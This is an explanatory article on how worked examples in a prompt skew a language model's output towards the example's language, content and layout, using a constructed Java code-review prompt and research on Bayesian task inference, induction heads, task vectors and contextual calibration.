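# How an example in a prompt skews a language model towards the example's language and style

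## What an example in a prompt does, and how one in Java can go wrong

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives to a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to get a response. Many prompts contain one or more worked examples, each pairing a sample input with the output the author wants. Examples are quick to write, and they convey things that are tedious to describe, like the layout of a report or the right amount of detail. Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and recommends three to five.

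A model may also carry over features of an example that the prompt's author never thought about, such as its language, tone, length or subject. *Skew* is a change in the output caused by a feature of the example that the author did not mean to teach. For instance, an author who wants short answers might show the model a short example that happens to be in Java. If the model then gives a short answer in Java to a question about Python, the use of Java is skew, but the shortness is not, because the author intended it.

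### How a model continues a prompt

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The software picks one of these, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again, and now "the" stands at 0.77. The loop repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the response. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole response is

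$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Every factor in that product depends on the entire prompt. The model receives the instruction, the example and the new input as one sequence of tokens, so the words of the example can shift the probability of each word in the answer. A label such as "Example:" is part of the same text, and is useful to the extent that the model has learned in training what such labels mean.

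Training initially sets these probabilities. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, so it may not do what the text asks. Jurafsky and Martin quote an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and responded, "The small dog crossed the road." An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, and it would translate the phrase. Nearly all chat assistants and coding tools run on instruction-tuned models. Both types have *defaults*, which are what a model's training makes it tend to produce when it is given no examples. For instance, many models write Python when asked for a small script in no particular language.

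A *zero-shot* prompt has an instruction and no example, a *one-shot* prompt has one example, and a *few-shot* prompt has a few. Papers also call an example a *demonstration* or a *shot*. The *query* is the new input that the model must respond to after the examples.

These terms took on their present meaning with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. "Few" then usually meant 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read at once. The paper also established the name *in-context learning* for when a model uses examples in its prompt to do a task, with no change to its weights.

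The last clause of that definition separates in-context learning from training. During training, a procedure compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the context and the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from that context. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever the model picked up is therefore gone when the conversation ends. An example in a stored prompt affects each query anew, and stops having any effect once someone deletes it. This makes it fairly easy to test for skew by running the same queries with and without the example.

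An example mostly shows a model what the task is and what form the answer should take. According to an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), the first example tends to bring the largest gain, while too many seem to make a model overfit to their details. An example may also add almost nothing. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, one example changed the share of correct first attempts by at most about a percentage point in C, C++ and Java, which the researchers attributed to the detailed format instructions already in the prompt. They were measuring correctness, so they could have missed a skew in style. But features of an example that look incidental can matter a lot. In *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025), removing the descriptive variable names from code examples lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points.

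A model sometimes scores lower with one example than with none. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no example, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues guessed that the models needed several examples to recognise the fill-in-the-blank pattern, but the prompt without examples also used a different format, so the example may not account for the whole drop. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) reports a larger gap on Java tasks. GPT-OSS 20B passed 42.17% of them with no examples and a fuller prompt, and 14.35% with three fixed examples and a bare prompt, so here too the examples may not account for the whole difference.

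### A code reviewer with one Java example

The following case is a constructed illustration. A team wants a model to review changes to its code. Most of the team's code is in Java, so whoever writes the prompt takes an example from there:

```
Review the code below. Report the most serious problem
and suggest a fix.

Example
Code:    String city = user.getAddress().getCity();
Class:   UserService
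Problem: getAddress() can return null, and the next call
         then throws a NullPointerException.
Fix:     Address a = user.getAddress();
         String city = (a == null) ? "unknown" : a.getCity();

Now review this
Code:    {code to review}
```

The team then runs the prompt on everything in its repository, which also holds some Python, some Rust and configuration files in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. Four of the queries look like this:

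| Query | Code | Real fault |
|---|---|---|
| Java | `int n = stock.get(item);` | `get` returns null for an item that is not in stock, and Java cannot turn null into an `int` |
| Python | `def add_tag(tag, tags=[]): tags.append(tag); return tags` | Python creates the default list only once, so separate calls share it |
| Rust | `fn last(p: &[f64]) -> f64 { p[p.len() - 1] }` | The program crashes when the list is empty |
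| YAML | `python-version: 3.10` | YAML reads 3.10 as the number 3.1, so the build asks for the wrong version |

The Java query closely resembles the example, and the example probably helps. For the others, there are three separate ways to fail.

The model may write its fix in Java. For the Python function, it might propose `if (tags == null) { tags = new ArrayList<>(); }`, which is not valid Python. This is *programming language confusion*, writing code in a language other than the one requested (here the request is implicit, because a fix for Python code should be in Python). The only fix in the prompt is in Java, which makes a Java answer more likely, while the Python code in the query has the opposite effect. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022) explains that `function method_name (` in a prompt pushes a model towards PHP, whereas `def` would push it towards Python,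 and that without such cues a multilingual model may write in any language. How often the model follows the example's language instead of the query's has to be measured. The failure is easy to catch because a Python parser will reject the fix. The counterpart in human languages is *language confusion*, answering in a natural language other than the one wanted, as when a sample review in German leads to German reviews for a team that reads English.

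A second failure is harder to notice. The model may write correct Python but still look for a Java fault. Because the prompt's only example is a null reference, it warns that `tags` could be `None`, Python's nearest equivalent, and adds a check. The check doesn't fix the real bug, which is the shared default list. In the Rust function the warning would make even less sense, since ordinary Rust references cannot be null, and the crash on an empty list would go unreported. This is an example of *semantic leakage*, in which an irrelevant detail of the prompt influences the meaning of the output. The model may also learn a *shortcut* from the prompt, a surface feature that predicts the answer in the examples but not in general. In the only example, code that uses a value without checking it goes with the answer "null reference", and the prompt has no case where one appears without the other.

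Code reviewers built on language models also make mistakes like this with no stray example to explain them. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025), a report on one such reviewer, describes a line of C++ that used "placement new", a form of the `new` operator that builds an object in memory the program already holds. The reviewer treated it as an ordinary allocation and warned of a memory leak. The report lists the error under missing language context. So a review that raises a concern from the wrong language does not by itself prove that an example skewed the model.

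The third failure is in the form of the answer. The example has a field called `Class`, and a YAML file has no classes. The model may put the file's name there, leave a dash, or make up a class, which is the worst outcome if another program reads the field. The author wanted the model to copy the layout, but the model cannot tell from one example that `Problem` and `Fix` belong in every review while `Class` belongs only in some. Code models can repeat their context very literally. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) found that when a neighbouring function was an unfinished stub, the first line the models wrote matched the stub's first line on a median of 93 to 98% of tasks across 23 models, depending on the stub. The stub was surrounding code and wasn't labelled as an example, so the figure does not transfer directly to a review template.

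A review can have one of these failures without the others. For example, the model could keep the pointless `Class` field in its review of the YAML file and still catch the version error.

### Unlike the examples, or unlike the training data

Machine-learning researchers usually call an input *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the data a model trained on. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no examples and 41.5% with several. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were out-of-distribution for GPT-3, and that the examples let it adapt.

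Skew depends on how the query compares with the prompt. A query is out-of-distribution in this second sense if it lacks a feature that all the examples share, even if it is common in the model's training data. The Python query is unlike the one example, which is in Java, but Python is among the most common languages in public code, and models are trained on a great deal of it. A query in a configuration language that only one company uses would be unlike both the example and the training data. A query in Java that calls an obscure internal library would be close to the example but rare in the training data.

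This is why a bad Python review is surprising. The model has seen plenty of Python and may well be able to find the shared-list bug when the prompt has no example. In that case, a team that tried the model on Python before writing the template would have seen nothing wrong. But if the model misses the bug just as often with the Java example removed, the example is not the reason.

### How close the reported cases come

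The Java case illustrates a pattern and is not a reported incident, but its elements appear in real prompts. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) lists few-shot templates for Java and Python among the prompts that the telecoms company used for code review. A general-purpose code-editing prompt, posted online as *edit prompt*, contains an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code, then a worked example about a Python web application.

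The nearest documented case involves facts, not programming languages. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Few-shot examples "leaking" into responses in Q&A system*, a developer describes an assistant built on GPT-3.5 that answered financial questions from supplied data. The prompt included examples to show the format, with strict instructions to use only the last dataset and to reply "answer not found" if the data was missing. Occasionally the assistant took its facts from the examples instead. *Trying out the new AI models*, a post on the forum of Discourse, which makes discussion software, calls a similar problem "contamination" and warns that a model learns the form of an example but may also treat its contents as something a user really said. Neither post gives a rate. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and one participant in the OpenAI thread remarks that models have become a lot more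 reliable at following instructions. Still, much like the imagined reviewer that finds null references everywhere, the developer's assistant reused content from an example meant only to show a format.

Such failures have three possible explanations. The model may infer too narrow a task, so that "review this code" becomes "find the null reference in this Java code". It may copy surface patterns such as syntax, labels and stock phrases, regardless of what it has inferred about the task. Or people may blame the example for errors that have other causes, such as the model's defaults, a vague instruction or a lack of ability.

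## First explanation: the model infers too narrow a task

A single example fits more than one task. The Java example in the code-review prompt fits "review any code", "review Java code" and "find null references" equally well. According to the first explanation, the model uses the example to infer which task the author wants, and the skew results from a reasonable guess based on too little evidence. A human contractor given the same prompt might also wonder whether the team only used Java.

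### Choosing among tasks the model already knows

The best-known version of this view comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography on Wikipedia tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so to predict the later words well, a model must infer from the earlier ones what kind of document this is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its *concept*, and argue that examples in a prompt lead the model to infer a concept in the same way. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The examples make it likely that a nationality comes next, while the information that Curie was Polish comes from GPT-3's training.

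Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probability of each task. For a task $t$ and examples $e_1, \dots, e_n$,

$$P(t \mid e_1, \dots, e_n) \propto P(t) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i \mid t)$$

The *prior* $P(t)$ is the probability of task $t$ before any examples. $P(e_i \mid t)$ is the probability that someone who wanted task $t$ would have given example $e_i$. The model's response is then an average over the tasks, weighted by each task's probability given the examples.

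An example with two tasks and invented numbers shows how this produces skew. "Review any code" has a prior of 0.9, and an author who wants it picks a Java example with probability 0.2 and a Python one with probability 0.3. "Review Java code" has a prior of 0.1, and an author who wants it picks a Java example with probability 0.99 (rounded to 1 here) and a Python one with probability 0.01.

| Examples in the prompt | Odds, "review Java code" to "review any code" | Probability of "review Java code" |
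|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One Java | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| Two Java | 25 to 9 | 74% |
| Three Java | 125 to 9 | 93% |
| One Java, one Python | 1 to 54 | 2% |

Each Java example multiplies the odds of the narrow task by five, because such an example is five times as likely if the task is narrow. The Python example divides those odds by 30. So three similar examples can do more harm than one, and adding a single different example can undo most of that harm.

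The calculation assumes that the author chose each example independently. But someone may take all three from the same Java folder because it happened to be open, in which case the second and third add little new evidence. An ideal reasoner would allow for this, but a language model may not.

The query is also evidence about the task, and Xie and colleagues include it in their formula. If a Python query is as informative as a Python example, it lowers the probability of "review Java code" to 2% after one Java example, and from 93% to about 32% after three. But the query doesn't make "find null references" less likely, because that task makes sense in Python as well. If the task has a prior of 0.1, against 0.9 for "report the most serious problem", and a tenth of serious problems are null references, then one example raises its probability to 53% and the Python query leaves it there. So the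 Bayesian account explains well why a reviewer would look for null references in Python, but much less well why it would write Java fixes for Python code.

Xie and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial dataset. They created five concepts, each a random process that determined which tokens tended to follow which, then generated 1,000 documents from them and trained small networks on the documents. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with their length, since a longer example contains more clues to its concept. By the same logic, a long Java example should narrow the task more than a one-line example. Examples didn't help networks trained on only one concept or on random sequences. In some settings, the first few examples lowered accuracy before further ones raised it, much as GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one example than with none. Xie and colleagues suspect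 that the prompt's odd structure, which jumps between unrelated examples, distracts the model at first.

Their networks also failed on concepts that were missing from the training data, as the theory predicts, because a task with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the examples are. Real transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can do better on tasks missing from their training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers to work out linear functions from examples. Each function corresponded to a direction in a ten-dimensional space, and the training covered only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When the angle was small, the transformers did well only on functions like those in training. When it was above about 120 degrees, out of a possible 180, they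 did about equally well on functions in every direction. An ideal Bayesian whose prior covered only the training functions could not have done that, so the transformers did better outside the training range by departing from Bayes' rule.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning, describes the inference as "amortized", meaning that training builds it into the network once and the network then reuses it on every prompt. The explanation doesn't assume that the model multiplies priors from a stored table. Nobody can look up the priors, which is a more practical problem. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) calls not knowing or controlling the hidden variable a major challenge. If researchers can choose the priors freely, the explanation can fit almost any behaviour after the fact, so experiments that could have contradicted it are stronger evidence than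 a good fit.

### Random labels and flipped labels

If examples only have to point to a familiar task, it shouldn't matter much whether their answers are right. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) by giving the examples random labels, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". They used six models, ranging in size from 774 million parameters to GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

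Other changes lowered performance more. In most set-ups, scores fell by 3 to 16 points when unrelated sentences replaced the example inputs. They fell by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the labels and the models predicted the label directly. When Min and colleagues showed inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. Performance therefore depended mainly on the kind of input, the set of possible answers and the layout. A prompt's author is likely to choose these features without thinking. In the code-review prompt, for example, the kind of input is Java.

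The result has limits, some of which Min and colleagues point out. They did not test longer outputs such as code or reviews. On one set of financial sentences, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the prompt, so that every positive example was labelled "negative" and the reverse, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the flip keeps its score, while one that follows it falls below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' scores hardly changed, and even the largest of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. So large models do use the pairing of inputs and labels, at least when it is consistent.

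Bayes' rule can accommodate both findings, though they look contradictory. With random labels, about half the examples fit the usual meaning of "positive" and half fit the reverse, so they cancel out and the prior determines the answer. Flipped labels all favour the reverse. It is harder to explain why small models didn't switch to the reverse after 16 flipped examples per class. Either their prior for the usual meaning was extremely strong or they were bad at using the evidence, and the scores alone don't show which.

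Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM, was better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". But its accuracy on flipped labels never fell below chance, whereas PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning made the model better at learning new pairings but increased its reliance on the labels' normal meanings even more. This matters for skew because a strong prior for the ordinary task should protect against a misleading example.

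Those models date from 2022 and early 2023. Later tests have mostly used small models, and their results conflict on how much size matters. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot learn flipped labels, because the label words carry too much meaning from training. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned flipped labels on one group of tasks, and improved with more examples. The type of task may therefore matter as much as model size.

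Liu (2026) challenges the Bayesian account more directly in *In-Context Fixation*. Liu gave six base models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, eight descriptions of animals that were all labelled "cat", then asked about descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51 to 86% when the examples had both labels. Liu accepts that the Bayesian account can explain this result, since eight "cat" labels in a row are good evidence that the answer is always "cat". Liu's objection is based on a variation that spread five nonsense labels, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", over the examples without any pattern. The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would treat these labels as uninformative and fall back on the sensible answer.

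That doesn't quite follow. After eight examples whose answer was always one of five made-up words, "answer with one of these words" is a fair guess at the task, which makes "dog" a poor answer. The experiment shows how tightly the answers in the examples can limit what a model produces, but the model could be limited in the same way by what it infers about the task. The experiment is also better evidence about base models than about chat assistants. Liu found the effect in instruction-tuned models when the prompt was plain text, but in one of them, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points.

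### When two tasks fit the examples equally well

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) uses deliberately ambiguous prompts to test models, whereas the Java example is ambiguous by accident. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were all positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were all negative restaurant reviews. The label could stand for the sentiment or the subject, and the 16 examples fit both rules. The paper then tests the models on cases where the two rules give different labels, such as a positive restaurant review.

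Both the base GPT-3 model, davinci, and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 were much more likely to classify text by sentiment than by subject, length or punctuation. They differed on MultiNLI, a test where the usual task is to say whether one sentence follows from another. When the genre of the text predicted the label just as well, the base model classified by genre in about 88% of cases, compared with 29 to 40% for the instruction-tuned model, depending on the genres. On comments that could be sorted by toxicity or by features like the religion they mentioned, neither model clearly used one more than the other.

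The genre of a text, like the programming language of a piece of code, is easy to spot and usually irrelevant to the task. If the comparison holds, a base model would be much more likely than an instruction-tuned one to infer the narrow task from a Java example. That fits the Bayesian account if instruction tuning changes the prior, since a model trained on thousands of ordinary requests should give ordinary tasks a higher prior probability. But answering the wrong question 29 to 40% of the time is still a high error rate. The results are also from January 2023 and use yes-or-no labels, and current models may well do better.

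Si and colleagues also tried to move the models towards the less usual feature, and this explanation fits those results less well. When they replaced half the examples with ones that only this feature could explain, text-davinci-002 went from following it 30.5% of the time to 51.6%, averaged over all the tests, and the base model went from 46.9% to 65.5%. Both shifts were in the right direction but much smaller than Bayes' rule requires. An ideal reasoner would have followed the feature nearly every time, since eight of the 16 examples now contradicted the other rule. An instruction that named the intended feature raised the rate by about 24 points for text-davinci-002 and lowered it by about two for the base model.

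### Traces of a task inside the model

The experiments so far used a model's answers to infer what it was doing. Two papers from October 2023 examined models' internal workings and found something that acts like a compact record of the task.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →". They saved the activations at the last arrow, from a layer partway through the network, and called this list of numbers a *task vector*. Then they ran the model on a new query with no examples and replaced the activations at its arrow with the task vector. Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with real examples, compared with 10 to 20% when they had neither examples nor vector. Even when the prompt's examples showed how to give the next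 letter of the alphabet, the model gave the capital letter 77% of the time if they inserted the vector for capital letters.

Todd, Li and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023) traced a similar signal to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. They summed the average outputs of these heads (ten in GPT-J) to get a *function vector*. On queries that the model got right when it had ten examples, adding the vector to a prompt with no examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% over six tasks, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. After text like 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the antonym 55% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

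This is good evidence that examples can switch on a task in the model, separately from the words they contain. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) come closest to answering whether that task is too narrow. Using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, they extracted function vectors for the same task from English examples, French or Spanish examples, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same task had little in common across formats. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B about "salty", the antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. The vector from French examples instead raised "su" and "dou", presumably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, and the vector from multiple-choice questions mainly raised an opening bracket.

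The vector stood for something like "give the opposite in French", which is a narrower task than "give the opposite". Opiełka and colleagues also built a more general vector from different attention heads in the same models. It made "sweet" more likely whichever format it came from, though these heads had much less influence on the answers. However, the test prompts already contained some translations into French, which made French answers easy for the models to produce, and the push towards French was negligible in the smaller models.

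It is also unclear how well such vectors explain the behavior of more recent models or longer outputs. Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with one-token answers. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and in Gemma 3 could not get function vectors to trigger a task without examples. The existence of these vectors also doesn't rule out copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that the heads behind function vectors are distinct from induction heads, which copy earlier patterns in the text, but that the two are correlated. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that seem to do some of both, continuing a pattern of abstract symbols instead of actual words. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025)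 conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples. If so, it would contain whatever all the examples share, including Java.

### How the evidence adds up

Bayes' rule becomes addition when written in log odds. Log odds of zero mean the two tasks are equally likely. In the worked example, the log odds of "review Java code" start at about −2.2, then each Java example adds 1.6 and each Python example subtracts 3.4.

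Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula of this kind to real models. For $N$ examples that all favour a task $t$,

$$\log \frac{P(t \mid N)}{1 - P(t \mid N)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the starting point, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less than the one before. The full formula also has a term for *steering*, which means pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction. The tests gave three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 examples, mostly answers in the manner of a given persona. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities on data left out of the fit.

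If the discount $\alpha$ were 0.5, three Java examples would raise the probability of the narrow task to about 64% instead of 93%. The curve is S-shaped, so the probability changes slowly at first, quickly around 50%, then slowly again. A prompt with two Java examples might therefore work well on Python but go wrong when someone adds a third.

The correlation of 0.98 is better evidence for the formula's shape than for the proposed cause. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants to average behaviour, and the data they left out differed in steering strength, not in the kind of task. Any process that grows with each similar example and eventually levels off would give much the same curve, and copying could be such a process.

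Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, show mathematically that, under their assumptions, an instruction shared by the whole prompt shifts the odds by a fixed amount, while evidence from examples keeps accumulating. They focus on the case where good examples make up for an instruction that the model did not meet in training, but the same effect can work against the prompt's author. Suppose the code-review prompt adds "the code may be in any language", and that this sentence is ten times as likely under the broad task as under the narrow one. With three Java examples, the probability of the narrow task falls from 93% to 58%. With five, it is back at 97%, or somewhat less if later examples count for less. On this view, a sentence of instruction works well against one unrepresentative example but poorly against a long run of them.

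### Telling inference from copying

Most skew is consistent with both inference and copying. Both predict a Java-style answer after a Java example, so only cases where their predictions differ help much in telling them apart.

Copying does not easily explain words that the prompt never contained. When Hendel and colleagues converted task vectors back into words, the vector for translating French into English gave terms like "English", although the prompt contained only word pairs and no description of the task. Likewise, a reviewer that warns that `tags` could be `None` has carried over the idea of a null reference from the Java example and expressed it in Python, whereas copying would have produced `null`.

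The explanations also differ on how much a counterexample should matter. If a model copied languages in proportion to how often they appeared, it would still write Java three-quarters of the time after seeing three Java examples and one Python example. By Bayes' rule, the same Python example cuts the probability of the narrow task from 93% to 32%. A single counterexample also had a large effect in Liu's experiment, where Qwen3-8B recognised 42% of the dogs when one of the eight labels was "dog" and none when all eight were "cat". Proportional copying would not produce such a jump, but Liu's own explanation would, since "dog" is not among the displayed answers when every label is "cat". However, the models that Si and colleagues tested responded to counterexamples much more slowly than Bayes' rule implies they should.

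A cleaner test would be to paste the same Java example into the prompt three times. Tong and colleagues point out that copying one instruction into every example adds no independent evidence. The same should hold for copied examples, so a model that infers the task should respond about as strongly to three copies as to one, and less strongly than to three different Java examples. A model that copies surface patterns should become more likely to write Java with each repeat.

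The query's language can also test this explanation. After one Java example, a Python query should almost rule out "review Java code" as the task, but not "find null references". If the model often looks for the wrong fault but nearly always writes its fixes in the right language, that supports the explanation. The explanation is a poor one if the model regularly answers Python with Java, because the Python query was strong evidence that the task wasn't limited to Java.

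## Second explanation: the model copies the surface of the examples

According to the second explanation, models continue the patterns they find in a prompt, whether or not those patterns matter to the task. A model that answers a Python question in Java may therefore be copying the example without having inferred anything about the task. Training on text rewards copying because most text is repetitive. A story keeps using the same surnames, and a source file declares one method after another in the same style. In the code-review prompt, the model would copy the example's Java along with its layout.

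### How two attention heads copy text

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a copying mechanism made of two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records, at each token's position, which token came before it. The later one, called an *induction head*, searches the text for a position where the recorded token matches the current one, and raises the probability of the token at that position. So if A was followed by B earlier in the text, and the model has just written A again, B becomes more likely.

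Suppose a prompt contains the Java method signature `public String getCity(User user)`, and the model has just written `public` in its answer. If each word and bracket counts as one token, the heads work like this:

| Current token | What the induction head finds | Token that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| `public` | `String`, marked "after `public`" | `String` |
| `String` | `getCity`, marked "after `String`" | `getCity` |
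| `getCity` | `(`, marked "after `getCity`" | `(` |
| `(` | `User`, marked "after `(`" | `User` |

Each copied token joins the text and becomes the current token for the next step. The heads can reproduce the whole signature this way without any information about what the method does. However, they only raise the probability of the tokens they copy, and other parts of the network may make different tokens more likely.

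The table doesn't explain why a fix for a Python function would begin with `public`. In the code-review prompt, a label is a more likely trigger. The example has `Fix:` followed by `Address`, so once the model writes `Fix:` in its own review, an induction head could favour `Address` and then the rest of that Java line. Every label in the prompt ends in a colon, so the head would have to match `Fix` as well, but Olsson and colleagues' definition allows for matches on several recent tokens. The prompt also contains the Python function under review, so after `def` the same mechanism would favour `add_tag`, which followed `def` there. If this kind of copying causes the skew, Java should appear mostly at the start of a field, and a fix that begins in Python should usually stay in Python.

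Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and in the same period the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models, which lack the second layer an induction head needs, didn't improve in this way. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, the one-layer models improved too. In small models with only attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit of earlier text. The researchers didn't switch off the heads in their large models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational. Later models also have induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B clearly specialised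 in this kind of matching.

The same mechanism can cause errors. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" does. Models got worse at predicting "Potter" once they formed induction heads, because they now predicted "Dursley" again. Writing Java because the earlier code was in Java would be a similar mistake.

Models also seem to copy common and rare words in much the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five small Pythia models (an open family often used in research) for the parts that repeat a sequence. They found different connections for common and rare tokens, but the connections were largely interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, a shared core gave at least 99% of the performance. So a model may copy an obscure class name like `UserService` about as easily as an ordinary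 word.

### Repeating answers from the prompt

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found a related tendency in GPT-3 called *majority-label bias*, a preference for answers that are common among the examples. After four examples of factual statements, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 repeated one of the four answers 50.2% of the time, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. When there is only one example, its answer is the majority. When the same model sorted texts into 14 categories, adding one example lowered its accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the model repeating the example's category.

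*Recency bias* is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt. When three positive film reviews came before one negative review, the model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. On the factual statements, it overused the answers from the first and second examples by about 8 percentage points, and those from the third and fourth by 14 and 16.

They also describe a *common-token bias* towards words that are frequent in the training data. The model chose the category "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though the test set contained equal numbers of both. This bias appears even without examples, so it is a default of the model and not a skew caused by the examples.

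Majority-label bias could be reasonable, because if three of the four reviews in a prompt are positive, the author's other reviews may be mostly positive too. Recency bias is harder to defend. Under the Bayesian account, the model multiplies together the evidence from each example, and the product is the same in any order. Unless the author chose the order for a reason, the last example shouldn't count more than the first.

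### Correcting for the bias

Zhao and colleagues' correction, *contextual calibration*, starts by measuring the bias. They keep the examples in the prompt but replace the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give every label the same probability. If $c_i$ is the probability of label $i$ for "N/A", and $p_i$ is its probability for a real query, the corrected probability is

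$$q_i = \frac{p_i / c_i}{\sum_j p_j / c_j}$$

Suppose a model has to label each code change "risky" or "safe". When the input is just "N/A", it gives "risky" a probability of 0.7 and "safe" 0.3. For a real change, it gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the real change's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86 for "risky" and 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33 for "safe". Scaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes to "safe" because the model gave "risky" a lower probability for the real change than for "N/A".

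The gains were often large. With four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. It also raised the smaller model's accuracy on the 14 categories from 25.9% to 61.6%. In four tasks, accuracy had been lower with one example than with none, and calibration removed this drop in three of them. Calibration helped less on open-ended answers. With four examples, the largest model's score on factual statements fell from 62.0% to 61.8%.

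Calibration suits a reviewer's "risky" or "safe" label much better than its written fix, because Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token of longer answers. It also assumes that all the labels should start out equally likely, which would be wrong for a team whose changes are nearly all safe. The result for "N/A" mixes the model's defaults with the effect of the examples, but a team could separate the two by measuring "N/A" again without the examples. According to *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025), the method requires a lot of computation when a program chooses new examples for each query, because it must measure the bias each time.

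### The order of the examples, and their likeness to the query

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put the same four film reviews in all 24 possible orders. With some orders, GPT-2 and GPT-3 models classified more than 85% of new reviews correctly, but with others they did little better than guessing. In most of the failures, the model gave one label far too often, as it would if it were repeating an answer from the prompt.

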